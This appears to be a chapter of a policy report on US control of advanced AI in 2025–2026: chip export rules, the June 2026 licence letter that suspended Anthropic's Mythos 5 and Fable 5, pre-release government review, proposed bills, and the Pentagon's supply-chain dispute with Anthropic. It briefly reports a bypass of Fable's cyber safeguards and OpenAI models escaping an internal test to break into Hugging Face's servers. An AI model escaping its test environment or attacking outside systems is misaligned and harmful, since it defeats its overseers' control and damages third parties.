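The rule's legal basis is also weaker than its scope suggests. BIS framed the rule as an export control by regulating the chip and treating a new use of it as a transfer. Morrison Foerster calls some of BIS's claims about the legality of earlier arrangements "significant but contestable". The public could comment only after the rule took effect, and had 60 days to do so. Congress has also exempted export control decisions from the law under which courts ordinarily review federal agencies, and under which they could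 review the Atomic Energy Commission. A company can still bring a constitutional claim or argue that officials exceeded their powers, but it has fewer ways to challenge BIS than a uranium mill had to challenge the Commission.

BIS (2026) announced that the rule was written "by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council, which is unusual for a BIS rule. Stan (2026), in *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*, quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations who had "never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS".

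### What four years of controls have achieved

The controls have held back Chinese computing. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of the Bureau of Industry and Security, told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make at most 200,000 AI chips that year, while Nvidia sells millions. Kessler had an interest in defending the policy, but Liang Wenfeng, the founder of the Chinese AI company DeepSeek, had already said in a 2024 interview that his company's problem was the ban on advanced chips and had never been money.

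Smuggling has made up part of the shortage. *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist, 2025) estimates that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips were smuggled into China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. If 140,000 chips all matched the H100 and were gathered in one place, they could perform nearly five training runs of 10^26 operations at the same time. In December 2025, federal prosecutors in Texas described a single network that had exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips, partly by relabelling them.

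The uncertainty in that estimate matters as much as its size. Researchers can't say within a factor of ten how many chips were smuggled in a year, while IAEA inspectors try to detect when a country's declared stock of nuclear material is a few kilograms short.

Chinese chips have filled part of the gap too. The Financial Times reported in August 2025 that DeepSeek had tried to train a new model on Huawei's chips, run into persistent technical problems and gone back to Nvidia's for training, while still using Huawei's to answer users' questions. Answering questions is easier to spread over weaker chips than training is, and every Huawei chip used for it frees an Nvidia chip for training. Sastry and colleagues warned in 2024 that export controls would give countries a reason to build a supply chain without American parts, and China has since gone a good way toward building one.

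Horowitz and Kahn correctly predicted that smuggling, substitution and more efficient algorithms would weaken the controls. They were probably too quick to conclude that chips aren't a bottleneck at all, since Chinese companies would have little reason to smuggle chips or rent them abroad if they could easily get enough at home. Yet the best Chinese open-weight models trail the American frontier by only a few months. The controls have affected the number of chips in China much more than the capabilities of Chinese models, in large part because algorithms have improved.

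### The shrinking requirement

Developers keep finding ways to get the same performance from less compute. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), by Anson Ho, Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues, compared language models released between 2012 and 2023. It estimated that the compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance had halved about every eight months, with an uncertainty range of five to fourteen months. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), by Ho and another group of colleagues, measured progress across many tests and found a somewhat faster rate.

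A model that takes 10^26 operations to train today just falls under the Diffusion Rule's control on weights. If the compute needed to train an equally capable model halves every eight months, it will fall by a factor of 64 in four years, to about 1.6 × 10^24 operations. If it falls threefold a year, the figure will be about 1.2 × 10^24. With halving every fourteen months it will be about 9 × 10^24, and with halving every five months about 1.3 × 10^23. In each case, a model with all the capabilities that worried regulators would be below the threshold by a factor of at least ten.

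The same arithmetic applies to the November rule. A customer who rents 760 H100s, just under the limit, would need more than ten years today for a training run of 10^26 operations. After four years of progress at the middle rate, the customer could train an equivalent model on the same chips in two months.

These estimates may overstate the danger from small developers. Hans Gundlach and colleagues, in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), tested many of the individual improvements and found that much of the gain appears only at large scale, so efficiency has improved far more slowly for small models than the headline rate. If that pattern continues, a developer with a few hundred chips will catch up later than the simple calculation implies.

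A bomb's need for material has not shrunk in this way. The plutonium bomb dropped on Nagasaki contained about 6 kilograms, and better designs can use less, but the physics of the chain reaction sets a minimum. Nobody has come near a 64-fold reduction in eighty years. The closest nuclear equivalent is in enrichment, which makes sense if chips are comparable to centrifuges. Modern centrifuges use about a fiftieth of the electricity that the old gaseous diffusion plants did, and they made secret enrichment much easier. That improvement took decades, whereas AI developers gain as much in less than four years at the rate that Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues measured. A bomb-maker also still needs kilograms of uranium, however it was enriched, and inspectors can look for it.

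How much this matters depends on what the controls are for. If the United States mainly wants to stay ahead of China, a falling compute requirement does limited harm, because American developers use the better algorithms too and still have more chips. But if the aim is to keep a particular ability out of everyone's hands, such as helping someone make a pathogen, the relative position of the two countries is irrelevant. That ability takes less compute every year, until people beyond the reach of the controls can obtain it. Sastry and colleagues accept this, and suggest that compute controls may delay the spread of a capability rather than prevent it, giving society time to prepare defences.

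The government could instead keep lowering the limit. To catch the same capability four years from now, BIS would have to divide the limit by 64, from 760 H100s to about twelve, or one and a half ordinary servers. Even if the limit halved only every fourteen months, it would fall to about seventy. Universities, hospitals and small companies worldwide own or rent machines of that size, and their suppliers would have to investigate every one of them.

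## Washington's control of model releases in 2026

Chip controls can limit who trains a frontier model, but they don't restrict a model that an American company has already trained and put on sale. In June 2026 the US government began to control finished models as well. It asked companies to let officials test new models before release. Ten days later it imposed a licence requirement that led one company to withdraw its two best models from all users worldwide.

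In April, Anthropic announced that its model Mythos was exceptionally good at finding and exploiting software flaws, which made it useful both for repairing computer systems and for breaking into them. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, an article from the left-leaning think tank Center for American Progress, traces the president's first order on model releases to this announcement.

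### An order that ruled out licences

President Trump signed *Executive Order 14409* on 2 June 2026. Most of it concerns the defence of government computers, but its third section deals with new AI models. That section gave the Treasury, the NSA and the agency that protects civilian networks 60 days to develop a classified process for testing how well models can carry out cyber operations. The NSA's director, after consulting other officials, would decide which models were capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Officials would share their assessments with developers "as appropriate", so a company might not know the threshold in advance.

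The same agencies had to design a voluntary framework that would let a developer ask whether a model it was building was covered, and give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to anyone else. The developer and the government would then choose "trusted partners" to receive it early. A power company or bank with a few weeks' early access to a model that finds software flaws can repair its own systems before attackers can use the model.

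Trump's order also states that nothing in the section authorizes a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. This clause applies only to that section, and the order elsewhere preserves every power that departments already hold under other laws. The Commerce Department could therefore require a licence under export law without violating the order.

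The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out weaknesses of a voluntary review. Major developers could decline to take part, the threshold could leave out dangerous models, and 30 days might not be long enough to find the risks. Federal systems that hold sensitive details about the most capable models would also be an attractive target for spies and hackers.

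### The letter of 12 June

On 12 June, Anthropic received an "is informed" letter from the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick. His department had used the same kind of letter in 2022 to stop Nvidia from selling its best chips to China. Anthropic now needed a licence before it could give any foreign national access to Claude Mythos 5 or to Claude Fable 5, which it had just released to the public. The rule covered foreigners abroad and in the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties but did not explain why the restrictions were necessary, according to a Bloomberg story carried by News Times, *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026).

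Anthropic could not reliably sort its users by nationality at short notice, so it disabled both models for everyone but kept its other models available. It announced this the same evening in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), objecting that the government was recalling a product used by hundreds of millions of people.

Lutnick relaxed the restrictions in two steps. On 26 June he allowed Anthropic to supply Mythos 5 without a licence to organizations listed in an annex to his letter and to their foreign employees. He also exempted Anthropic's own foreign staff, as Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* describes. At the same time, and perhaps in return, the company committed to working with the government on "protocols and standards and releases". Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's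 Mythos* (2026) notes that the letter did not elaborate on this.

Fable remained unavailable for four more days. On 30 June, Lutnick withdrew all the controls, 18 days after imposing them (Cyber Security News, *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, 2026). In a post quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, he attributed the decision to BIS's evaluation of the "diversion risks now presented" by the models, meaning the chance that a controlled item will end up with a forbidden user.

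### What officials thought had gone wrong

Both sides agree that someone had bypassed some of Fable's safeguards (the filters and training meant to stop it from helping hackers), but they disagree about how much this mattered.

*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, by the law professor Alan Rozenshtein (2026), summarizes the government's side as given by David Sacks, the White House's former chief adviser on AI. A trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government, reportedly Amazon, demonstrated the bypass to officials. The administration asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and the company refused. Sacks described the result as the "operability of a cyber weapon" and accused Anthropic of putting its consumer product ahead of safety. On this account, officials used export law reluctantly and only after asking had failed.

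Anthropic said it had received only verbal evidence of a narrow bypass. It had reviewed a report that it believed was the basis for the letter, and said the technique uncovered a few minor software flaws that were already known and that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find without any bypass. The company said it had tested Fable's safeguards for thousands of hours before the launch with the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute and private testers, and that nobody had found a bypass that worked universally. It conceded that somebody probably would eventually, and said it relied on monitoring to catch misuse quickly.

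In *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent* (Hoefer, 2026), a Washington lobbyist mentions a third possibility: according to a single-source report, officials also feared that a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos. Anthropic replied that nobody in government had raised this with the company.

Joseph Hoefer distinguishes two tests for deciding whether to control a model. Officials can act only when the model lets an adversary do something that other available models do not, or they can act whenever a model has a dangerous ability, however common that ability is. Anthropic's defence is convincing only under the first test. There is also a serious argument for the second, since a government can't take back an ability once it has spread. The second test is also easier to apply, because officials don't need to know what every other model can do, and Hoefer expects agencies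 to move towards it for that reason.

Nuclear controls have always used the broader test with little trouble, because hardly anyone outside a few governments can make fissile material. But almost every frontier AI model can do something an official could call dangerous, so the same test would cover nearly the whole industry. On the public evidence, Anthropic probably had the better case about this particular bypass. The government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with similar abilities, which is hard to explain if those abilities were the problem. Critics suspected retaliation, since the Pentagon had blacklisted Anthropic earlier in the year.

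But officials were right about the general danger. In July, OpenAI models escaped from an internal test and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The June letter would not have prevented this, because it applied to a different company and to access by foreign users, and only OpenAI was using the escaped models.

### A prompt sent from Ohio

Under Lutnick's letter, using Fable 5 could require an export licence even if the weights never left the server and nothing crossed a border. For example, a licence would be required if a Canadian engineer living in Columbus, Ohio, on a temporary work visa typed a question into the model and the server running it in Virginia sent her a few paragraphs in reply.

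Export rules treat the release of controlled technology or source code to a foreign national inside the United States as an export to that person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residence. Lawyers call this a deemed export. The rule exists because a foreign employee who is shown the secret design of a jet engine, for example, can take that knowledge home. American citizens and permanent residents are exempt, so the engineer's colleague with a green card could use Fable without it counting as an export.

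The engineer clearly counts as a foreign person. The government still has to show that the model is controlled "technology" and that answering her question "releases" it.

The export rules define technology as information required to develop, produce or use another item. A blueprint for a controlled machine clearly qualifies. The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) notes that Lutnick never identified the items for which Fable and Mythos were required. It also found no earlier case in which the department had treated a model itself, as distinct from its weights or source code, as controlled technology. The Biden administration's Diffusion Rule had put certain weights on the control list, but the next administration declined to enforce it.

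It is even more doubtful that the engineer received a release. The Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* relies on a 2016 rule in which BIS explained that seeing an item briefly is not necessarily a release, and that theoretical or potential access is not a release. The foreign person must learn something about the technology itself. The engineer sees an answer but not Fable's weights, design or source code. BIS's earlier opinions that remote access is not an export were still on its website in June.

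In January the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, a bill to bring remote access under export law. Lawyers take this as evidence that BIS did not already have the power to regulate it. The evidence isn't conclusive, because legislators sometimes pass a law to confirm a power an agency claims. But BIS itself seems to have recognised that its authority was in doubt by November, when it regulated rented computing by requiring a licence for the chips.

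Lutnick cited two legal grounds, and neither fits the engineer's case well. The first was a part of the 2018 export control statute that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security, and the second was a rule against exports that might reach military intelligence services in certain countries, including China and Russia. Canada isn't one of those countries, so to apply the rule in Ohio, the government would have to argue that the engineer might pass what she learned to someone who is covered. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported abilities gave officials a factual basis for worrying about foreign spies, but calls it unprecedented to turn that worry into a licence requirement for every foreigner in the world.

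The government has a better argument if it focuses on the answer the engineer receives. Rozenshtein suggests that an answer could be controlled technology if it contained information needed to develop or use something that export law already covers, such as certain equipment and software for cyberattacks. If Fable gave the engineer working attack code at her request, Anthropic would certainly have released something to her. Requiring a licence for answers of that kind would be quite defensible.

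But Lutnick's letter covered the whole model, so it also applied to an engineer who wanted help with a spreadsheet. To justify this, the government would have to show that Anthropic's filters couldn't separate the dangerous answers from the rest, which depends on the disputed facts about the bypass. The Harvard Law Review adds that the answers a user might request don't exist yet, so a ban on access to the model restricts only potential access to them.

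Rozenshtein calls the legal framework "facially plausible", while the Harvard Law Review finds the treatment of a prompt as a release "a considerable stretch", but both think that handing over the weights would be a release. Because some Anthropic employees work directly with the weights, the letter's legal basis was strongest for foreign staff, by far the smallest group affected, and weakest for the public.

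### Copying a model through its answers

The best reply to these objections is that a developer can copy some of a model's abilities without seeing its weights. In distillation, the developer sends the model a huge number of prompts, records the answers, and trains another model to respond in the same way. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek and other foreign laboratories of doing this to its models.

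If distillation works, keeping a model's weights on a guarded server protects the technology less than it seems to, because every answer the company sells contains a little information about how to imitate the model. This is another difference from nuclear technology, since a power station's customers cannot use its electricity to rebuild the reactor. Because of distillation, the Commerce Department could argue that remote access to a model amounts to a gradual release of the technology.

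The Harvard Law Review responds by comparing a model's answers to a program's object code. A skilled engineer can recover much of the source code from object code, though slowly and with difficulty. Yet the deemed export rule covers source code and expressly excludes object code. By the same logic, a model's answers shouldn't count as a controlled release merely because someone could use enough of them to imitate the model.

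This argument is persuasive for the engineer in Ohio, who would need to ask far more questions than an ordinary user. It is less persuasive for a laboratory running an organized campaign through thousands of accounts, since distillation may be much cheaper than training a frontier model from scratch. But a government worried about such campaigns would want to limit the number of questions and check who was behind each account. Nationality is a poor substitute for these measures, because a lone Canadian user poses no distillation risk, while a Chinese laboratory could hire Americans to send its prompts.

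### How far the June letter reached

The June letter controlled the use of a finished commercial product and ended up affecting all of its users, most of whom had no interest in hacking. No Cold War nuclear control took something away from so many people at once. Those controls affected perhaps a few hundred thousand workers and their families. But the disruption in June was much milder than anything in the Atomic Energy Act, because users lost only one company's best models for 18 days and could switch to a competitor.

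The letter restricted access within Anthropic by nationality. The company's foreign researchers lost access immediately and regained it two weeks later through a general exemption. The Atomic Energy Commission also screened staff, but it assessed each person individually. Rozenshtein notes that such a control might exclude some of the people who could repair the safeguards, and that a permanent one would make it very hard for American laboratories to recruit the foreign talent they depend on.

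The letter compares worst with the past on procedure. According to the *Complaint* (2026) filed by Protect Democracy, a nonprofit suing for the government's records, Anthropic had ninety minutes to comply. The government needed only a letter from a cabinet secretary, and there was no hearing, whereas in the *Progressive* case it had to persuade a judge, who heard the magazine's lawyers and gave his reasons.

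Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House committee in July that the controls had not gone through an interagency review and that the law did not require one, S&P Global (2026) reported. "Is informed" letters are normally much narrower. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* explains that they usually require a licence for dealings with particular customers, such as a Chinese chip factory, and often come before a public rule. A warning would let the customer stockpile before the rule arrived. This reason for haste hardly applies to a model that hundreds of millions of people were already using, unless officials believed that attackers were already exploiting the bypass.

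Some members of Congress wrote to Lutnick on 18 June with questions about what they called a "significant new application" of export law (*Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026, published by Rep. Liccardo's office). Five days later Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued to strike down the directive. It argued that the department had exceeded its powers and that the models' answers fall under a legal exemption for "informational materials". Lutnick withdrew the controls a week later, which probably left a court little to decide. The government had similarly ended the *Progressive* case before a higher court could rule on the government's legal theory.

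### A voluntary review that companies hesitate to refuse

OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 on 26 June, while most of Anthropic's customers were still cut off. At the government's request, OpenAI started with a small group of trusted partners whose names it had shared with officials. Altman told the public that this was bad news and that OpenAI had planned an open launch. On 8 July, the administration gave OpenAI "the green light" for general release, according to an Axios report quoted by the Center for American Progress.

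The agencies met their deadline for the framework. On 3 August an unnamed White House official told reporters that it was finished but would not reveal its contents or which companies had agreed to it. The official acknowledged that the document was unclassified but said "that doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone". It was still secret on 10 September, when CBS News published *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Gold (2026), in *Democrats press White House on still-secret AI framework*, reported another attempt by members of Congress to obtain it on 6 October. A week later Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, was still asking which models it covered, who had seen it, and whether it prevented companies from sharing models with foreign governments.

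Protect Democracy asked four agencies for the framework on 7 August under the Freedom of Information Act, and sued them on 1 September when no documents arrived. It wants the text of the framework, the names of the participants, and the criteria officials use to decide who receives a model early, as well as the terms of GOLD EAGLE, a clearinghouse for software flaws that the White House launched in July and described only in a short press release. It isn't asking for the classified tests or thresholds. The group argues that the information loses its value within weeks, because each new model goes through a review whose rules outsiders can't read.

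Keeping the tests secret is easy to defend, because publishing what the NSA looks for would help attackers and let developers train their models to pass. It is much harder to justify keeping the procedure secret as well. The Atomic Energy Commission kept its bomb designs secret, but Congress published the law setting out who needed a licence, the penalties for acting without one, and how to appeal. In 2026, a start-up that wants to know whether it could become a trusted partner has no equivalent text to read.

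The administration continued to prefer agreements to legislation. On 29 September Trump signed an order that made "Super Intelligence" the government's preferred name for AI, and technology executives signed a separate accord (Compton, 2026, *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'*). Vice President JD Vance praised the policy of working with AI companies instead of regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*). Five days later Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force led by the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton (Carter, 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*). By early December the force had given frontier developers until the end of the year to hire outside safety auditors.

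The Center for American Progress calls the arrangement a licensing system that is voluntary "in name only". It concedes that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same, but objects that no statute authorizes the system and no outsider can check it. A president could give one political party's organization early access to a powerful model before an election and deny it to the other, or hold back one company's model while approving a competitor's, and the public might never find out.

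In practice the review is probably closer to a licence than to a favour, and it lacks the deadlines, published standards and right of appeal that usually come with a licence. Defenders can fairly say that the order leaves companies free to refuse, that officials did not send the June letter because Anthropic had refused a review, and that a short delay is worthwhile if it lets hospitals and utilities repair their systems first. But Anthropic had let the government test Fable's safeguards before the launch, and cooperating did not protect it. The letter also showed that officials have a much stronger power to use if a company refuses a request. OpenAI agreed to its limited launch exactly two weeks after Anthropic received the letter. It may have agreed anyway, but companies in that position can hardly treat the request as an ordinary one.

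### What Congress might put in its place

Few people on either side of this argument want the government to have no power over releases. Anthropic said in a statement on 12 June that officials should be able to block unsafe releases through a process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". *Check Before Launch*, from the centrist think tank Third Way, argues for mandatory vetting on the grounds that the government already has a standing veto, so a law could only make it more orderly.

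Bills began to appear in July, when members of the House proposed a "kill switch" law after OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face. The law would let the government shut down or restrict risky models (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack*). In September, Senator Bernie Sanders went much further with a bill to ban superintelligence permanently and create a cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence (Barrett, 2026, *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*). In October, Senator Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, set out six principles for a law.

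Anthropic had been circulating its own bill, which leaked in October. According to the headline of Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s proposed AI safety bill*, the bill would apply only where 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage are at stake, and would effectively make the Commerce Department the only agency able to stop a model. The Next Web reported that the government would have to convince a court that a catastrophe was imminent. It also reported that the bill would override some state laws, and that after safety advocates objected, Anthropic promised to rewrite that part.

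This would nearly reverse June's procedure, because the government would first have to go to a judge, as it did in the *Progressive* case, and prove something close to the direct and immediate harm that courts require before they forbid a publication. The bypass of Fable's safeguards, as Anthropic describes it, would have fallen far short of that standard. Even Sacks's version might have failed, because the existence of a tool that could be used as a weapon doesn't prove that an attack is about to happen. A company that has just lost its best products for 18 days has good reasons to want a high standard of proof. But dangerous models may give no warning of an imminent disaster, and a court could easily receive the evidence too late.

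*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three proposals that were before Congress in early December. All three would create a regulator within the Commerce Department, provide for testing of advanced models, and allow the government to block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws.

Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before any advanced model could be released, which Hashim and colleagues regard as writing the administration's current practice into law. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act prescribes the least and sets no binding federal safety standards. According to *Frontier Act Section by Section* (2026), from Trahan's office, the bill's July version relied on government-licensed private verifiers to judge whether the largest developers were managing catastrophic risks, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation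 per day. That version defined catastrophic risk as the risk of a single incident killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion in damage.

The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, is the strongest of the three and the only one with sponsors from both parties. Its Republican sponsor, Celeste Maloy of Utah, had already introduced another AI bill in August (Deseret News' *Can we keep AI from risking national security?*, 2026). Under the draft, government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before anyone, including the company's own staff, used them. Officials could also limit how fast a developer's models improved, or how much computing and other input went into them, and require humans to keep overseeing the research, which could amount to a ban on fully automated AI research. The commerce secretary would almost immediately receive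 emergency powers to halt a model, but most of the other provisions would take 18 months to come into effect. Until then, companies would face something like the June letter, with a firmer legal basis but without the standards meant to guide the use of those powers.

*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), a shorter proposal from November, borrows most directly from nuclear practice. The Washington Sun hosts the document, which names no author or organization. The proposal would treat AI as the country already treats "nuclear materials, dangerous pathogens, and weapons systems". The government's standards institute, the Energy Department's laboratories, and the defence, intelligence and health agencies would have six months to publish a scale of AI hazards and the safeguards that each level requires. The scale would cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss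 of control over AI. Federal examiners would work inside the leading companies, as they do at large banks and nuclear power plants, with full access to models and buildings. They would examine only national security matters, not business decisions or content moderation. Companies that sold AI for high-risk military work and knowingly hid serious dangers could be liable for the harm.

The framework copies the regulation of nuclear facilities, which Hatz found the most hopeful part of the comparison, and leaves out state ownership and secrecy about research. With a published scale, officials would also have had to say in June which level they thought Fable had reached. But the Energy Department can assign a nuclear facility to a hazard category largely by adding up the radioactive material inside it and working out how far an accident could spread. Unlike that material, a model can become more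 dangerous when someone finds a new way to prompt it. Examiners might place a model at a low level on Monday and learn of a bypass on Friday that puts it two levels higher. The framework contains no rule for what would then happen to the people already using the model.

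## Private owners and the state: the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic and proposals to nationalize

When the Commerce Department cut foreigners off from Anthropic's best models in June 2026, the company was already in court with the Pentagon over restrictions on the use of Claude, its family of models. The Pentagon wanted fewer restrictions than Anthropic would accept. They disagreed about whether the maker or the state decides what a powerful technology may be used for. That question hardly arose with nuclear weapons, because the state owned them.

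### Two uses that Anthropic refused

The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) sets out facts that neither side disputes. American intelligence and defence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and from March 2025 the Pentagon used a special version called Claude Gov. The Pentagon gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 awarded it an agreement worth up to $200 million over two years. Anthropic's terms allowed the military to use Claude for offensive cyber operations and foreign intelligence analysis, but not for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare, in which a weapon attacks without human intervention.

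In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to drop every restriction and let the military and its contractors use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept the two on autonomous weapons and surveillance. Amodei told officials by email that Claude wasn't reliable enough for autonomous weapons, where a mistake could be grave. On surveillance, he argued that AI makes possible things that existing law was not written to address. For example, American agencies can buy records of people's movements from data brokers without a warrant, and a model could combine them into a profile of almost anyone, so allowing only lawful uses would limit surveillance less than it seemed to.

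Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth objected mainly to a supplier having any say in how the Pentagon used its AI. In January he had ordered that every Pentagon contract for AI include an "any lawful use" clause. On 24 February he told Amodei that Anthropic's concerns were "understandable", but that other suppliers had never raised them. He threatened to designate Anthropic a supply chain risk if it did not agree by 5 p.m. on 27 February. He said he might instead use the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law for directing industry in the national interest, to make Anthropic provide Claude without the restrictions. The threats were hard to reconcile because the first implied that Claude was a danger to national security, while the second implied that it was essential.

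### The supply chain label

Congress created the designation in case an enemy sabotaged the military's equipment, for example by hiding a back door in it. Officials had never applied it to an American company, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Motion for Preliminary Injunction*. On 27 February, President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. Hegseth then announced that no company doing business with the military could have any commercial dealings with Anthropic, but that Anthropic would have to keep serving the Pentagon for up to six months. Formal letters dated 3 March followed, under two statutes.

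The legal effect was much narrower than the announcement. Government lawyers later told the court that military contractors could still use Claude for other work. A contractor could even use Anthropic's coding tool to write software for a national security system. But a customer who had read only Hegseth's post had good reason to leave Anthropic.

### Two courts, two answers

Anthropic had to challenge the two letters in different courts. In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin suspended the president's order, Hegseth's announcement and one of the letters on 26 March. Her *Preliminary Injunction Order* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) left the Pentagon free to stop using Claude and choose another supplier, a right Anthropic had never disputed.

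On 27 August, Lin ruled for Anthropic on nearly all its claims. She found that the government had retaliated against the company for its public criticism, had given it no chance to respond beforehand, and had misused the statute. The government's entire justification for its three measures was a four-page memorandum, written after two of them had been taken. The memorandum relied on the claim that Anthropic had back-door access to models the Pentagon was using, which the government had since backed away from. The government's lawyers also conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings nobody can fully inspect. The government's remaining reason was that it did not trust Anthropic, largely because of the company's public statements.

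The federal appeals court in Washington, which heard the challenge to the other letter, was more sympathetic to the Pentagon. On 8 April it refused to suspend the designation. The judges weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against judicial management of military AI supplies during an active conflict, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. On 25 September the court ruled for the Pentagon by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" to stop it from performing authorized tasks (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*).

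The ruling depended on the meaning of a few words in the statute, which covers the risk that someone will sabotage a system, maliciously add an unwanted function or "otherwise manipulate" it, so as to "deny" or disrupt its operation. Anthropic argued that these words describe hostile acts. The majority decided that "manipulate" can simply mean to control skilfully and "deny" can mean to decline. *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), published by CCIA, a trade association that had filed a brief for Anthropic, quotes the majority as looking at "*what* Anthropic does, not *why* Anthropic does it". Judge Karen Henderson dissented, writing that the majority's reading makes a contractor a risk as soon as it is willing and able to enforce restrictions that the department finds unreasonable.

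Henderson's reading seems better, because the list begins with sabotage and malicious functions, which suggests that the last item is also hostile. Anthropic's restrictions were also purely contractual. The company had no technical means of enforcing them and could not see how the Pentagon used the model.

The majority's concern was still reasonable. At the hearing in May, Judge Neomi Rao called the model "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, Joel Thayer (2026) argues that the military faces operational uncertainty when the supplier of a critical system reserves control over lawful uses. The Pentagon would depend on Anthropic for every new version, and nobody can yet read a model's weights to check whether its developer has trained it to hold back. Because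 the same is true of every AI supplier, this is a good reason to test models thoroughly or buy from someone else, but a weak reason to label a single company a security risk.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. A week later, 17 former officials, including former national security advisers Susan Rice and Jake Sullivan, supported the request. They pointed out that Congress gave this court exclusive jurisdiction over such designations, so its ruling applies nationwide, as Vincent (2026) reported in *Former U.S. officials urge D.C. Circuit to reconsider decision*. The court had not decided by 20 November. That day, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that it would probably agree to rehear the case, since it had reversed similar rulings in three major cases since 2018. For now, the Pentagon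 may remove Claude from its systems and bar it from defence work. If the ruling stands, officials will have some of an owner's power over how a product is used without buying the company that makes it.

### Why a nuclear contractor could not refuse

Union Carbide enriched uranium for the government for decades but had no say in which targets the Air Force chose. The government owned the plant, the uranium and the finished bombs. A contractor's only real choice was whether to keep working. Du Pont built and ran the Hanford plutonium plant during World War II for its costs plus a fee of one dollar, then left in 1946. General Electric took over the work, and the government kept the reactors and the plutonium.

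The scientists had no more leverage than the companies. In July 1945, Szilárd and about 70 colleagues signed a petition asking President Truman not to use the bomb on Japan before publishing surrender terms and giving the Japanese a chance to accept them. Truman probably never saw it. In 1949, J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the Los Alamos laboratory, advised against a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb. Truman ordered the work anyway, and in 1954 the Atomic Energy Commission revoked Oppenheimer's security clearance.

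Anthropic could refuse because it owned Claude and had plenty of other customers. The Pentagon agreement was worth at most $100 million a year, while Anthropic took in $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, as Fortune reported in November from a securities filing. Losing the contract was therefore a mild threat, but Hegseth's announcement was much more dangerous because it targeted the company's other customers. Lin found that the measures threatened to cripple Anthropic. She suspended most of them within a month, so the company's later revenue doesn't disprove her finding.

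The Pentagon could not have solved the problem by seizing a copy of Claude, either. A warhead can stay in service for decades, but an AI model falls behind the frontier within months, so the military would still need the people who develop new models.

### What the state would take over

The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission's top recommendation to Congress in November 2024 was to fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which the commission meant AI at least as good as humans at every mental task. Despite the name, the government would have signed long contracts with AI developers, cloud providers and data centre companies rather than taking over any companies. It would also have given the project the Pentagon's highest priority rating, which requires suppliers to fill an order before all others, so the project would have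 received chips and electrical equipment ahead of commercial customers.

This approach copies the Manhattan Project's urgency without its government ownership. A company could own a model built with public money and still refuse the Pentagon some use of it, as Anthropic did.

In *Situational Awareness* (2024), the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner predicted an arrangement closer to the Manhattan Project. He expected the government to bring the leading laboratories and cloud companies into a joint project by 2027 or 2028, with the core researchers working in a secure facility. The companies might formally continue to exist as contractors, but the state would control the most advanced models and decide who could use them.

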